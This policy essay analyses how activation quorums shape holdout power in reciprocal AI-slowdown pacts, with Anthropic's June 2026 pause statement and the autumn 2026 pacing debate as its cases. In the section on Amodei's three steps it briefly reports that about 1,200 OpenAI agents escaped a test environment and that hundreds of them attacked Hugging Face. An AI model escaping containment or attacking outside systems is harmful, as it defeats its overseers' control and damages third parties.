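# Activation quorums for reciprocal commitments among frontier AI developers

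## What an activation condition is and how it creates holdout power

A reciprocal commitment is a promise that binds one party only if specified others make or keep the same promise. States put such promises into treaties, and companies have put them into industry pacts. In 2026 people repeatedly suggested them as a way to slow AI development without any one frontier developer having to go first. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, though people disagree about where that line falls. Every reciprocal commitment needs an activation condition, which is the stated test the parties must meet before the promise binds them. The quorum is the level of participation the test requires, such as four companies, or companies that together own 80 percent of the industry's computing power.

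Developers attach a condition to their commitments because slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage. While one developer holds a model back, its rivals can release a better one and take its customers, investors and best researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on both companies and countries. American labs and officials fear that a US-only slowdown would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused because, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs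 Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), none could be confident the others would follow.

Developers sometimes slow down alone. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, a company that waited a year by itself would probably fall well behind.

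A developer promises to slow only if others do. The situation is roughly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An unconditional promise to slow lets the rival benefit from racing while the developer slows. A promise to slow only if the rival does removes that option, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, holds that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. Assurance contracts, in which people carry out their pledges only if total pledges reach a threshold, rest on the same logic. Treaty drafters use a minimum participation clause, which sets how many or which states must ratify before the treaty enters into force. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund,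 2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have one, and *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) notes that such clauses are especially common where states have strong incentives to free-ride.

Some safety promises need no condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic unilaterally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but he treated limits on the pace of progress as a separate step that needs industry-wide coordination. A developer making a promise that depends on other developers has to say which ones it is waiting for, and how many. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same, and the reporter for Fortune (2026) had to guess that this meant OpenAI, Google,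 xAI and Meta.

It also matters whether the condition depends on promises or on conduct. If each developer's promise binds only once the others have stopped, each waits for the rest and nobody stops. A pact that activates on signature avoids this deadlock because it binds every signatory at the same time. Verifying compliance is a separate task.

### Activation, trigger and exit

An activation condition specifies who has to join a commitment before it takes effect. It differs from a trigger, which is the event that calls for restraint, such as a model showing a dangerous capability in testing or a training run exceeding a certain size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists several size triggers measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Bilge's proposal would allow models above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international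 laboratory and would prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold for their proposed multinational consortium at 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could adopt any of these training thresholds without settling how many signatories it needs to take effect.

Either test can be met without the other. If enough developers have joined but no model has crossed the danger line, the pact is in force but developers don't have to do anything yet. It is much worse if a model crosses the line while the pact is one signature short, because developers then have no obligation under the pact to respond.

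A third clause sets the rule for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under most proposals to limit AI development, the agreement would eventually end, because broad restrictions would mean giving up the technology's benefits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which contains the June statement, says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, "what lifts it," and who adjudicates.

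An exit clause can undo the choice of quorum, though. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Suppose a pact starts once developers with two-thirds of the industry's compute have joined, and a similar clause frees every member as soon as any developer releases a model over the limit. Any capable outsider, however small, can then end the pact, so it needs something close to unanimity to continue.

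### Three rules for a quorum

Under named-party unanimity, every party on a fixed list must join before the promise binds anyone. The rule is easy to state and check, and once the promise takes effect, no listed rival is free to race ahead. But it also makes every listed company a veto holder, meaning a party the others need to reach the quorum. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, reads Anthropic's June statement as a condition of this kind and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of the rivals will never join. That reading is contestable, since Anthropic's wording does not clearly require every rival to join. The complaint is a fair one about unanimity, though, because few rules would better suit a company that wants credit for a promise without having to act on it.

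A headcount quorum requires a given number of parties, whichever they are. The only thing anyone has to determine is who counts as a developer. The weakness is that a small company counts as much as a large one.

A share threshold requires the parties to account together for a set percentage of some quantity, such as emissions in a climate treaty, or compute or revenue in an AI pact. If the parties can agree on the quantity and get honest figures for it, a share threshold is a better measure of what they care about than a headcount.

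Drafters can also combine rules. *A Special Class of TU games*, a set of Paris Dauphine lecture notes on voting, gives the European Union as an example. The Union accepts a decision when at least 55 percent of member states, and no fewer than fifteen, support it and those states hold at least 65 percent of the Union's population. Another combination requires one or two named parties plus a minimum number of the others.

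### Five developers

Suppose the industry has five developers. A has 30 percent of the compute, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. They are considering a pact that activates once its signatories' combined share of compute reaches a threshold *q*.

A developer has a veto if the others cannot reach the quorum *q* without it. If its share is *s*, the others hold 1 − *s*, so it has a veto when 1 − *s* < *q*, or equivalently when *s* > 1 − *q*. XYZ Homework's *Math in Society*, an open textbook, uses the same test for voting bodies in general, under which a player has a veto if the total weight minus that player's weight is below the quota.

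The quantity 1 − *q* also limits leakage when the pact activates. Leakage is the part of the restrained activity that stays with, or moves to, parties outside the pact. Members hold at least *q* at activation, so outsiders hold at most 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 80 percent, leakage can be at most 20 percent, so any developer with more than 20 percent of compute holds a veto. A and B each do. Together they have 55 percent, so activation requires at least another 25 percent from C, D and E. C and D have 35 percent, C and E have 30, and D and E have exactly 25, so any two of the three are enough but no one of them is. C and E therefore have the same ability to block, even though C has twice as much compute.

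The usual measure of this power is the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If the developers sign one at a time, in random order, the one whose signature brings the total to the quorum is pivotal. A developer's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Five developers can sign in 120 different orders. E is pivotal only if it signs fourth, after A, B and either C or D. There are two choices for who signs last and six ways to order the first three, so E is pivotal in 12 orders and its index is 0.10. C and D are in the same position, so each also has an index of 0.10. The remaining 84 orders divide equally between A and B, which gives each an index of 0.35.

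Gaps of this kind between weight and power are common. HKUST course notes describe a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107 and the New Democrats 31. No party had a majority and any two could form one, so the New Democrats had as much power as the Liberals. Shapley and Shubik warned in 1954 that a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended. A merger among the five developers could create such a bias. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and D and E, both smaller than C, merge. The merged company has 25 percent and becomes a third veto holder. It also reaches exactly 80 percent with A and B, so C is never needed and loses all its influence over the pact, despite having a fifth of the industry's compute.

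At a threshold of 67 percent, no developer has a veto, because a veto requires more than 33 percent and the largest developer, A, has 30. If A stays out, the other four can still activate the commitment with their combined 70 percent. A can block activation if any one of the other four also stays out.

If the threshold is instead a number of developers, a rule of three out of five lets C, D and E activate the pact with 45 percent of the compute. The two largest developers, which hold the other 55 percent, can then continue outside it. A rule of four out of five guarantees that the pact covers at least 70 percent. Requiring all five covers all of the compute and gives each developer a veto.

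| Activation rule | Veto holders | Most compute outside at activation | Combinations that activate, of 32 | Power index, A to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | none | 55% | 16 | 0.20 each |
| Four of five | none | 30% | 6 | 0.20 each |
| 67% of compute | none | 30% | 8 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.18, 0.18, 0.10 |
| 80% of compute | A and B | 20% | 4 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| All five | all | 0% | 1 | 0.20 each |

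The fourth column shows how hard each quorum is to reach, which the index does not measure. The developers' scores on the index always add up to one, so they show only how influence is divided. Each developer scores 0.20 under both a three-of-five quorum and unanimity, yet half of all possible combinations of developers activate the pact under three of five, and only one combination does under unanimity. The index also treats every signing order as equally likely, which will not be true of rival companies with histories and alliances.

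Adding a compute threshold to a minimum number of developers sometimes has no effect. Requiring four developers and 67 percent of compute is the same as requiring four developers, since even the four smallest have 70 percent. Both conditions matter if the rule requires three developers and half the compute. The developer minimum stops A and B from activating the pact as a pair, and the compute threshold stops C, D and E from activating it with 45 percent.

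### What a holdout can get

A holdout is a party that delays or refuses to join, either to extract concessions or to benefit from the others' restraint. Changing the quorum strengthens one of these motives and weakens the other.

A holdout may seek concessions, such as exemptions or a more generous compute cap. Suppose the pact is worth a fixed amount to the group, and members bargain over how to divide it through such concessions. Paris Dauphine sets out a theorem about which divisions are stable, meaning that no group of members could do better by breaking away and forming the pact among themselves. In a stable division, every party without a veto gets nothing. If the others can activate the pact without E, they can collect its full value without E, so they could drop E and take back any share it had obtained. At the 80 percent threshold, the same reasoning applies to C and D, so A and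 B divide everything. At 67 percent, no member has a veto and no division is stable, because some group could always activate the pact without the rest and do better. Under unanimity, every division is stable, so the theory cannot predict who gives way.

The theorem assumes that a party left outside gets nothing, which is badly wrong for an AI slowdown. If A, B, C and D stop and E does not, E spends those months catching up and signing their customers. Small developers that the quorum can spare may therefore hold out to benefit from the others' restraint, regardless of their bargaining strength. A and B can't do this at an 80 percent threshold, because the pact never starts if either stays out. As veto holders, they can hold out only for better terms or because they prefer the race.

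The leakage ceiling is guaranteed only on the day of activation, since business can move to outsiders afterwards. It also counts only the activity that the drafters chose to measure. If the five developers make up 85 percent of world compute, an 80 percent threshold among them covers as little as 68 percent of the world's total. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) makes a related objection to a slowdown confined to the United States. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowing, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. The harm outsiders can do is also not proportional to their share of compute, as it roughly is to a share of carbon dioxide emissions. Anthropic points out that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and one determined developer with 20 percent of the compute might be enough to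 undermine the pause.

That is an argument for a high quorum, but raising the quorum also gives more developers a veto. Under a share threshold *q*, outsiders can keep at most 1 − *q* of the compute, and any developer with more than 1 − *q* has a veto, so lowering the first limit also lowers the second. At 70 percent, none of the five developers has a veto. A gains one just above 70 percent, B above 75, C above 80, D above 85 and E above 90. The exact wording matters because "at least 80 percent" leaves C without a veto and "more than 80 percent" gives it one. By 91 percent, the threshold effectively requires unanimity, and E, with a tenth of the compute, can block the pact just as A can. Headcount thresholds involve the same tradeoff in larger steps. Requiring four developers instead of three cuts the worst leakage from 55 percent to 30, but it lets any two companies block the pact, where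 it used to take three.

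## Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it would pause if others did

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote it with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. It was the first major publication from the institute, which opened in March, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026). Most of the essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic says AI already does much of the work, but does not claim to have a system that can do this. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates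 the true productivity gain.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think is unlikely. AI might automate most of the work while people still choose the research directions and check the results. They think the industry is heading toward this second future. Or AI systems might take over the whole process, with consequences the two say they cannot predict. The offer to pause comes in the essay's closing paragraphs, as an option they want the world to have ready.

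### The condition, phrase by phrase

Anthropic makes the offer in one sentence. If developers had systems for verifying a slowdown, it writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

In the June statement, Anthropic forecasts its own behaviour ("We expect that we would"), so strictly speaking the statement is not a reciprocal commitment, and Anthropic would break no promise if it didn't pause. Felstead reads it more generously, as a market leader declaring itself prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same.

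The verification systems do not exist yet, and until they do, no number of willing companies is enough. The systems would have to let developers confirm that rivals around the world had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. Anthropic admits that this is harder than most arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such regimes took decades to build and "we don't have that long".

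"Slow down or temporarily pause" covers anything from a delay of a few weeks to a complete halt. Anthropic doesn't say how much the others would have to slow, so nobody can count how many companies have slowed enough. It also doesn't say whether it would match the most cautious of them or the least cautious.

The quorum depends on "other developers", a phrase that gives no number and could mean all of them or only some.

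"At or near the frontier" narrows the group, but Anthropic doesn't define its limits with a list of companies, a capability score or a maximum number of months behind the leader. Including companies "near" the frontier makes the group larger, which could make a pause harder or easier to reach. It would be harder if Anthropic is waiting for everyone in the group, because each extra company could block the pause, and easier if Anthropic is waiting for only some of them, because each extra company could help make up the required number.

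The phrase "also did so" requires other companies to actually pause. Read literally, this condition leads to deadlock, with every company waiting for the others to stop first. Anthropic seems to have a more workable joint start in mind, because it goes on to describe labs "agreeing to stop under the same conditions".

That description is also the closest Anthropic comes to naming a quorum. It says a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Fortune presented this as the condition for Anthropic's support. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, presented it as what any meaningful pause would need, which is closer to the text. This requirement sets a minimum without specifying what would be sufficient. Since "multiple" means at least two, the minimum is two labs in two countries,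 which Anthropic and one foreign lab would meet if Anthropic counts itself. Anthropic seems unlikely to settle for so little. An AFP report in Geo News, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), took the countries to be chiefly the United States and China, though Anthropic names neither in that passage.

Anthropic also does not say who would adjudicate a pause, though it says that a credible one needs an adjudicator and wants each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped. For now, Anthropic itself would decide whether the others had done enough.

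### Two pauses that fit the wording

Suppose the verification systems exist, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and two leading Chinese developers all halt their large training runs and let inspectors confirm it, but xAI continues. Anthropic could keep training on the grounds that xAI is near the frontier, and could quote its own warning that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. On this reading, the offer requires unanimity among developers near the frontier, but unanimity is harder to check because the offer has no fixed list of who they are.

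If only OpenAI and one of the Chinese developers halted and admitted inspectors, while Google, Meta, xAI and the other Chinese developer carried on, Anthropic could pause. Other frontier developers would have stopped verifiably, and together with Anthropic they would make three well-resourced labs in two countries. On this reading, the offer is a small headcount quorum with a requirement about countries.

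So Anthropic could keep going after five rivals had stopped, or stop after two had, and either decision would fit what it wrote.

Anthropic's reasoning suggests something between the two. It worries that a slowdown might simply let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". If so, the strength of the developers left outside matters more than the number that have joined. A rule based on this worry would start a pause once no outsider could take the lead before the pause ended. Anthropic did not include that rule in its June statement, but it had already put something like it into its own safety policy.

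### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow a rival's behaviour to change what they require of themselves. Most of these clauses work in the opposite direction from the June offer, because they let a rival's conduct loosen a restriction the company is already under.

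Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing safeguards. GovAI's initial reaction was still rather negative, mainly because it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

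Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay its work. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress.

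If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so a single competitor can end it by catching up, however careful that competitor is.

If competitors also have such models, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their safety, but only if it has strong evidence that "all competitors" in that position can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition must hold for every member of a group that Anthropic defines by capability instead of by name. A single competitor can therefore keep the duty from applying, either by being careless or by being so secretive that Anthropic has no strong evidence about it.

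A single competitor can trigger the remaining commitment. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Anthropic therefore accepts a quorum of one when the duty is light, but sets the quorum at every relevant competitor when the duty could hold back its most capable models. This is some evidence that the June offer requires something close to unanimity, because a pause could hold Anthropic back at least as much.

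Neither of the two duties to delay applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and one of its competitors is careless, which is what most people would call a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments don't cover. It says it keeps the commitments "high-level and limited" because in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions hold.

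A single rival can activate OpenAI's April 2025 clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's post announcing the change refers to "another frontier AI developer", but the clause does not define "frontier". The rival must also release the system, so a dangerous model used only internally would not count. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

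The requirements that OpenAI might adjust are substantial. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. No rival or outside body has a say in whether another developer's release justifies a change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement when citing the framework.

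Google DeepMind asks even less of the rival. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, covers models that could help people carry out attacks. When the company judges whether such a model's safeguards are adequate, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level of capability with less effective safeguards. If one has, the framework treats Google's own release as less likely to add material risk. One model is enough, and its maker need not be a frontier developer. Google DeepMind may also recommend weaker security against model theft if comparable public models have weaker security.

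This argument is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker who can already use a poorly guarded model gains little from a well-guarded one. But when every developer reasons this way, each release with weaker safeguards helps to justify the next. Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors it considers when deploying systems that accelerate AI research, where an extra developer with weak safeguards could add a great deal of risk. The company makes these judgments itself, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, criticises the limited external accountability.

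Google DeepMind also comes close to endorsing unanimity. It writes that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and that the whole frontier field must adopt the very strong security it recommends for models that could fully automate AI research. These are claims about what would work, and the company does not promise to do more if everyone else agrees.

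These clauses would cause problems for a pause with a small quorum. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and one Chinese developer stop training new models but keep selling their existing ones. A developer outside the pause then releases a dangerous system with weak safeguards. OpenAI could consider relaxing the safeguards on its existing models while still keeping to the pause. The parties to a pact that starts without everyone would need to agree not to loosen their other safety rules because of an outsider's conduct.

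### The critics

Anthropic's rivals did not take up the offer at first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, which also pointed out that a lab proposing an agreement on when to stop "keeps building until it does".

The timing made people suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on the Monday of the same week, as The Irish Times noted, after a May funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune added that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also mentioned the filing alongside the call for a slowdown. A company that has just moved ahead could gain from a pause that keeps its rivals from catching up.

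That suspicion is weaker than it seems. A pause would also stop Anthropic from developing the products its new investors would be paying for, and rivals who thought it locked in Anthropic's lead could refuse to join. Still, the loose wording makes the suspicion hard to dismiss. If Anthropic had promised to stop once three named companies had stopped, it would have risked having to follow through. The sentence it published carried little of that risk, so it is weak evidence of either good or bad motives.

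Some critics opposed slowing down at all. People in the industry and White House officials said that Anthropic exaggerated the risks to slow its rivals, according to Geo News. Fear of losing the lead to China was another obstacle. Anthropic's reference to "multiple countries" partly addresses this fear, since a pause confined to American labs would not meet that condition. But if the second country has to be China, the Chinese developers could together block the pause. Under a small quorum, no single Chinese developer would be essential, but their government could keep all of them from joining.

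Anthropic was also in a poor position to recruit a Chinese partner. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that month to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models. The Council also mentioned reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. A Chinese developer would have reason to doubt that Anthropic could keep a bargain without the US government's consent. However, President Trump said he had discussed possible cooperation on AI safety during his visit to Beijing, so an agreement between the two governments was at least conceivable.

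### Should a first offer be vague?

Anthropic presented the essay as the start of a discussion and planned to spend the following months talking with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, and to publish the results. A company at that stage has good reasons not to name a quorum. Listing the rivals that must pause would give each of them a veto, and the list might soon be out of date. Requiring only a small number of rivals to pause would tempt them to hold out. Precise terms could also increase the legal risk, since an agreement among competitors to stop developing products may breach US antitrust law.

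Vagueness weakens the incentive that a conditional offer is supposed to create. A rival's decision to stop might complete the quorum on one reading of the offer but not on another. Compared with carrying on, stopping gains the rival *b* if Anthropic follows and loses it *c* if Anthropic does not. Stopping is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that Anthropic follows satisfies *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If being left behind is three times as bad as a joint pause is good, the rival has to be more than 75 percent sure that Anthropic will follow. The June wording gives it little basis for that much confidence.

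Anthropic could have named one combination of developers whose pause would be enough for it to pause too. This would have given its rivals something to rely on while leaving most of the offer open. For example, it could have said that it would stop if OpenAI, Google and one leading Chinese developer stopped under inspection, and that it might also stop under weaker conditions. It would not have had to define the frontier, and because another combination might also have been enough, no company could have been sure that its refusal would keep Anthropic from pausing. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* already has this structure. In it, Anthropic lists circumstances in which it will delay its work and says that it may also do so in others.

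## The autumn 2026 exchange on pacing and the antitrust suit

In the six months after the June statement, the leading developers talked a great deal about slowing down together, but most of the firm commitments that followed were ones a company could keep by itself.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came first, in July. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. They did not commit their companies to anything, so there was no promise for an activation condition to apply to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing such tools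 voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since the summer, and he feared that safety work could not keep up. A July incident at OpenAI also alarmed him. About 1,200 of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight.

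Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to make its rivals do the same. In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Holland & Knight, such limits could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

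The outline of the second step gives no quorum. It refers to "frontier AI companies within democratic countries", which is as open-ended as "other developers" in the June statement. But Amodei did narrow the group. The June statement called for labs in multiple countries, while the September plan leaves China to the third step, so no Chinese developer can block the second. The second step therefore does nothing about leakage to China. Amodei proposed to address that by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

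He would rather not depend on a quorum. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Such a law would cover as much of the American industry as named-party unanimity without giving any company a veto, but Congress could block it by declining to pass it.

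### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right about research, the second step could slow releases but little else.

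David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, came closer to naming a quorum, though he meant his remarks as a rebuke. On 13 September he told Amodei and Altman that Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier", and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them to agree not to build it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

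That is a quorum of two named parties. It would be enough only if the two were so far ahead that nobody else could exploit the slowdown, and Google's releases that autumn make this doubtful. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

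On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord as a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Internal controls and outside auditors belong with Amodei's first step, but the accord is the nearest that American companies came in 2026 to a joint start, since six of them signed at once and none had to wait for the others. Nvidia would be an odd inclusion in a list of frontier developers because it is mainly a chip company.

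### What changed in November

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree to a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. He wants labs to settle how to measure progress and what a developer must show before passing the ceiling, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One candidate measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a logarithmic scale, where lower is better, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities, though he doesn't know which ones, could appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

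The scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so other labs can't compare their own models with them. Later stages of training can also make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. This work is useful for defining the trigger and the exit rule, but even full agreement on both would leave open how many labs must accept the ceiling before it binds any of them.

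On 30 November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work, Freedom Bunker reports.

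The gap between those figures may show how much competition matters to Anthropic. It accepts a two-week wait while its rivals are not bound by one, and says it would accept a wait four to six times as long if a law bound them too. This is an inference, and there could be another explanation, such as Anthropic wanting to try a short wait first.

Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, and said it would extend its six-week training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Both steps depend on Anthropic's own progress, and rivals can neither activate nor cancel them.

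Two changes of wording in the second essay matter for the quorum. In September, the second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law made this difficult. In November, Amodei summarised that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said he had always thought so. This is hard to reconcile with the June statement, though perhaps he had a longer and more general pause in mind. Still, a rival deciding whether to stop in the hope that Anthropic would follow should probably now expect Anthropic to slow down at most.

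Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published a memo on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the company under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Why did OpenAI match only the first step?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic made an unconditional promise, and its main rival matched it within a day. The steps that needed several companies had no stated quorum, and no comparable promise followed. One could take this as limited evidence that a developer does better to go first than to wait for enough others, at least while nobody has said how many are enough.

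That reading has a weakness. The unconditional promise was to admit evaluators, a far smaller sacrifice for a developer than holding back research, so OpenAI might have matched it on any terms. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act. Sacks argued that, after the Hugging Face attack, it was simply good business to trade some power for reliability, given what customers want and what a damaging cyberattack could cost in court. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei also calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, so companies that meant to agree on a quorum later would still begin by admitting them.

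Critics explain the first step less charitably. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes it as a way to raise rivals' costs, since a burden that Anthropic takes on voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot.

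This could explain why two large companies both liked the first step. It explains Anthropic's training delay less well, since the delay burdens Anthropic heavily but not its rivals. Townhall also complained that the September essay left out product liability. In November, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposed any weakening of liability, which is an odd position for a company seeking legal protection.

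The delay is a better test of going first than the evaluators were, because it is unconditional and requires a large sacrifice. If OpenAI or Google delays a training run in response, the case for going first becomes much stronger. If they copy only the steps that require little sacrifice, the size of the sacrifice was probably what mattered in September. Google's four releases don't settle the question, since all of them came before Amodei announced the delay.

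### What antitrust law does to a conditional promise

Antitrust law gives companies another reason to leave the quorum unstated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, it finds the agreement illegal without considering the justification. Courts reserve this rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, such as price fixing, bid rigging and restrictions on output.

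A pact to slow AI development looks a lot like a restriction on output, because competitors agree to hold back products. Holland & Knight think that if a court classifies it as only that, a safety justification is unlikely to save it.

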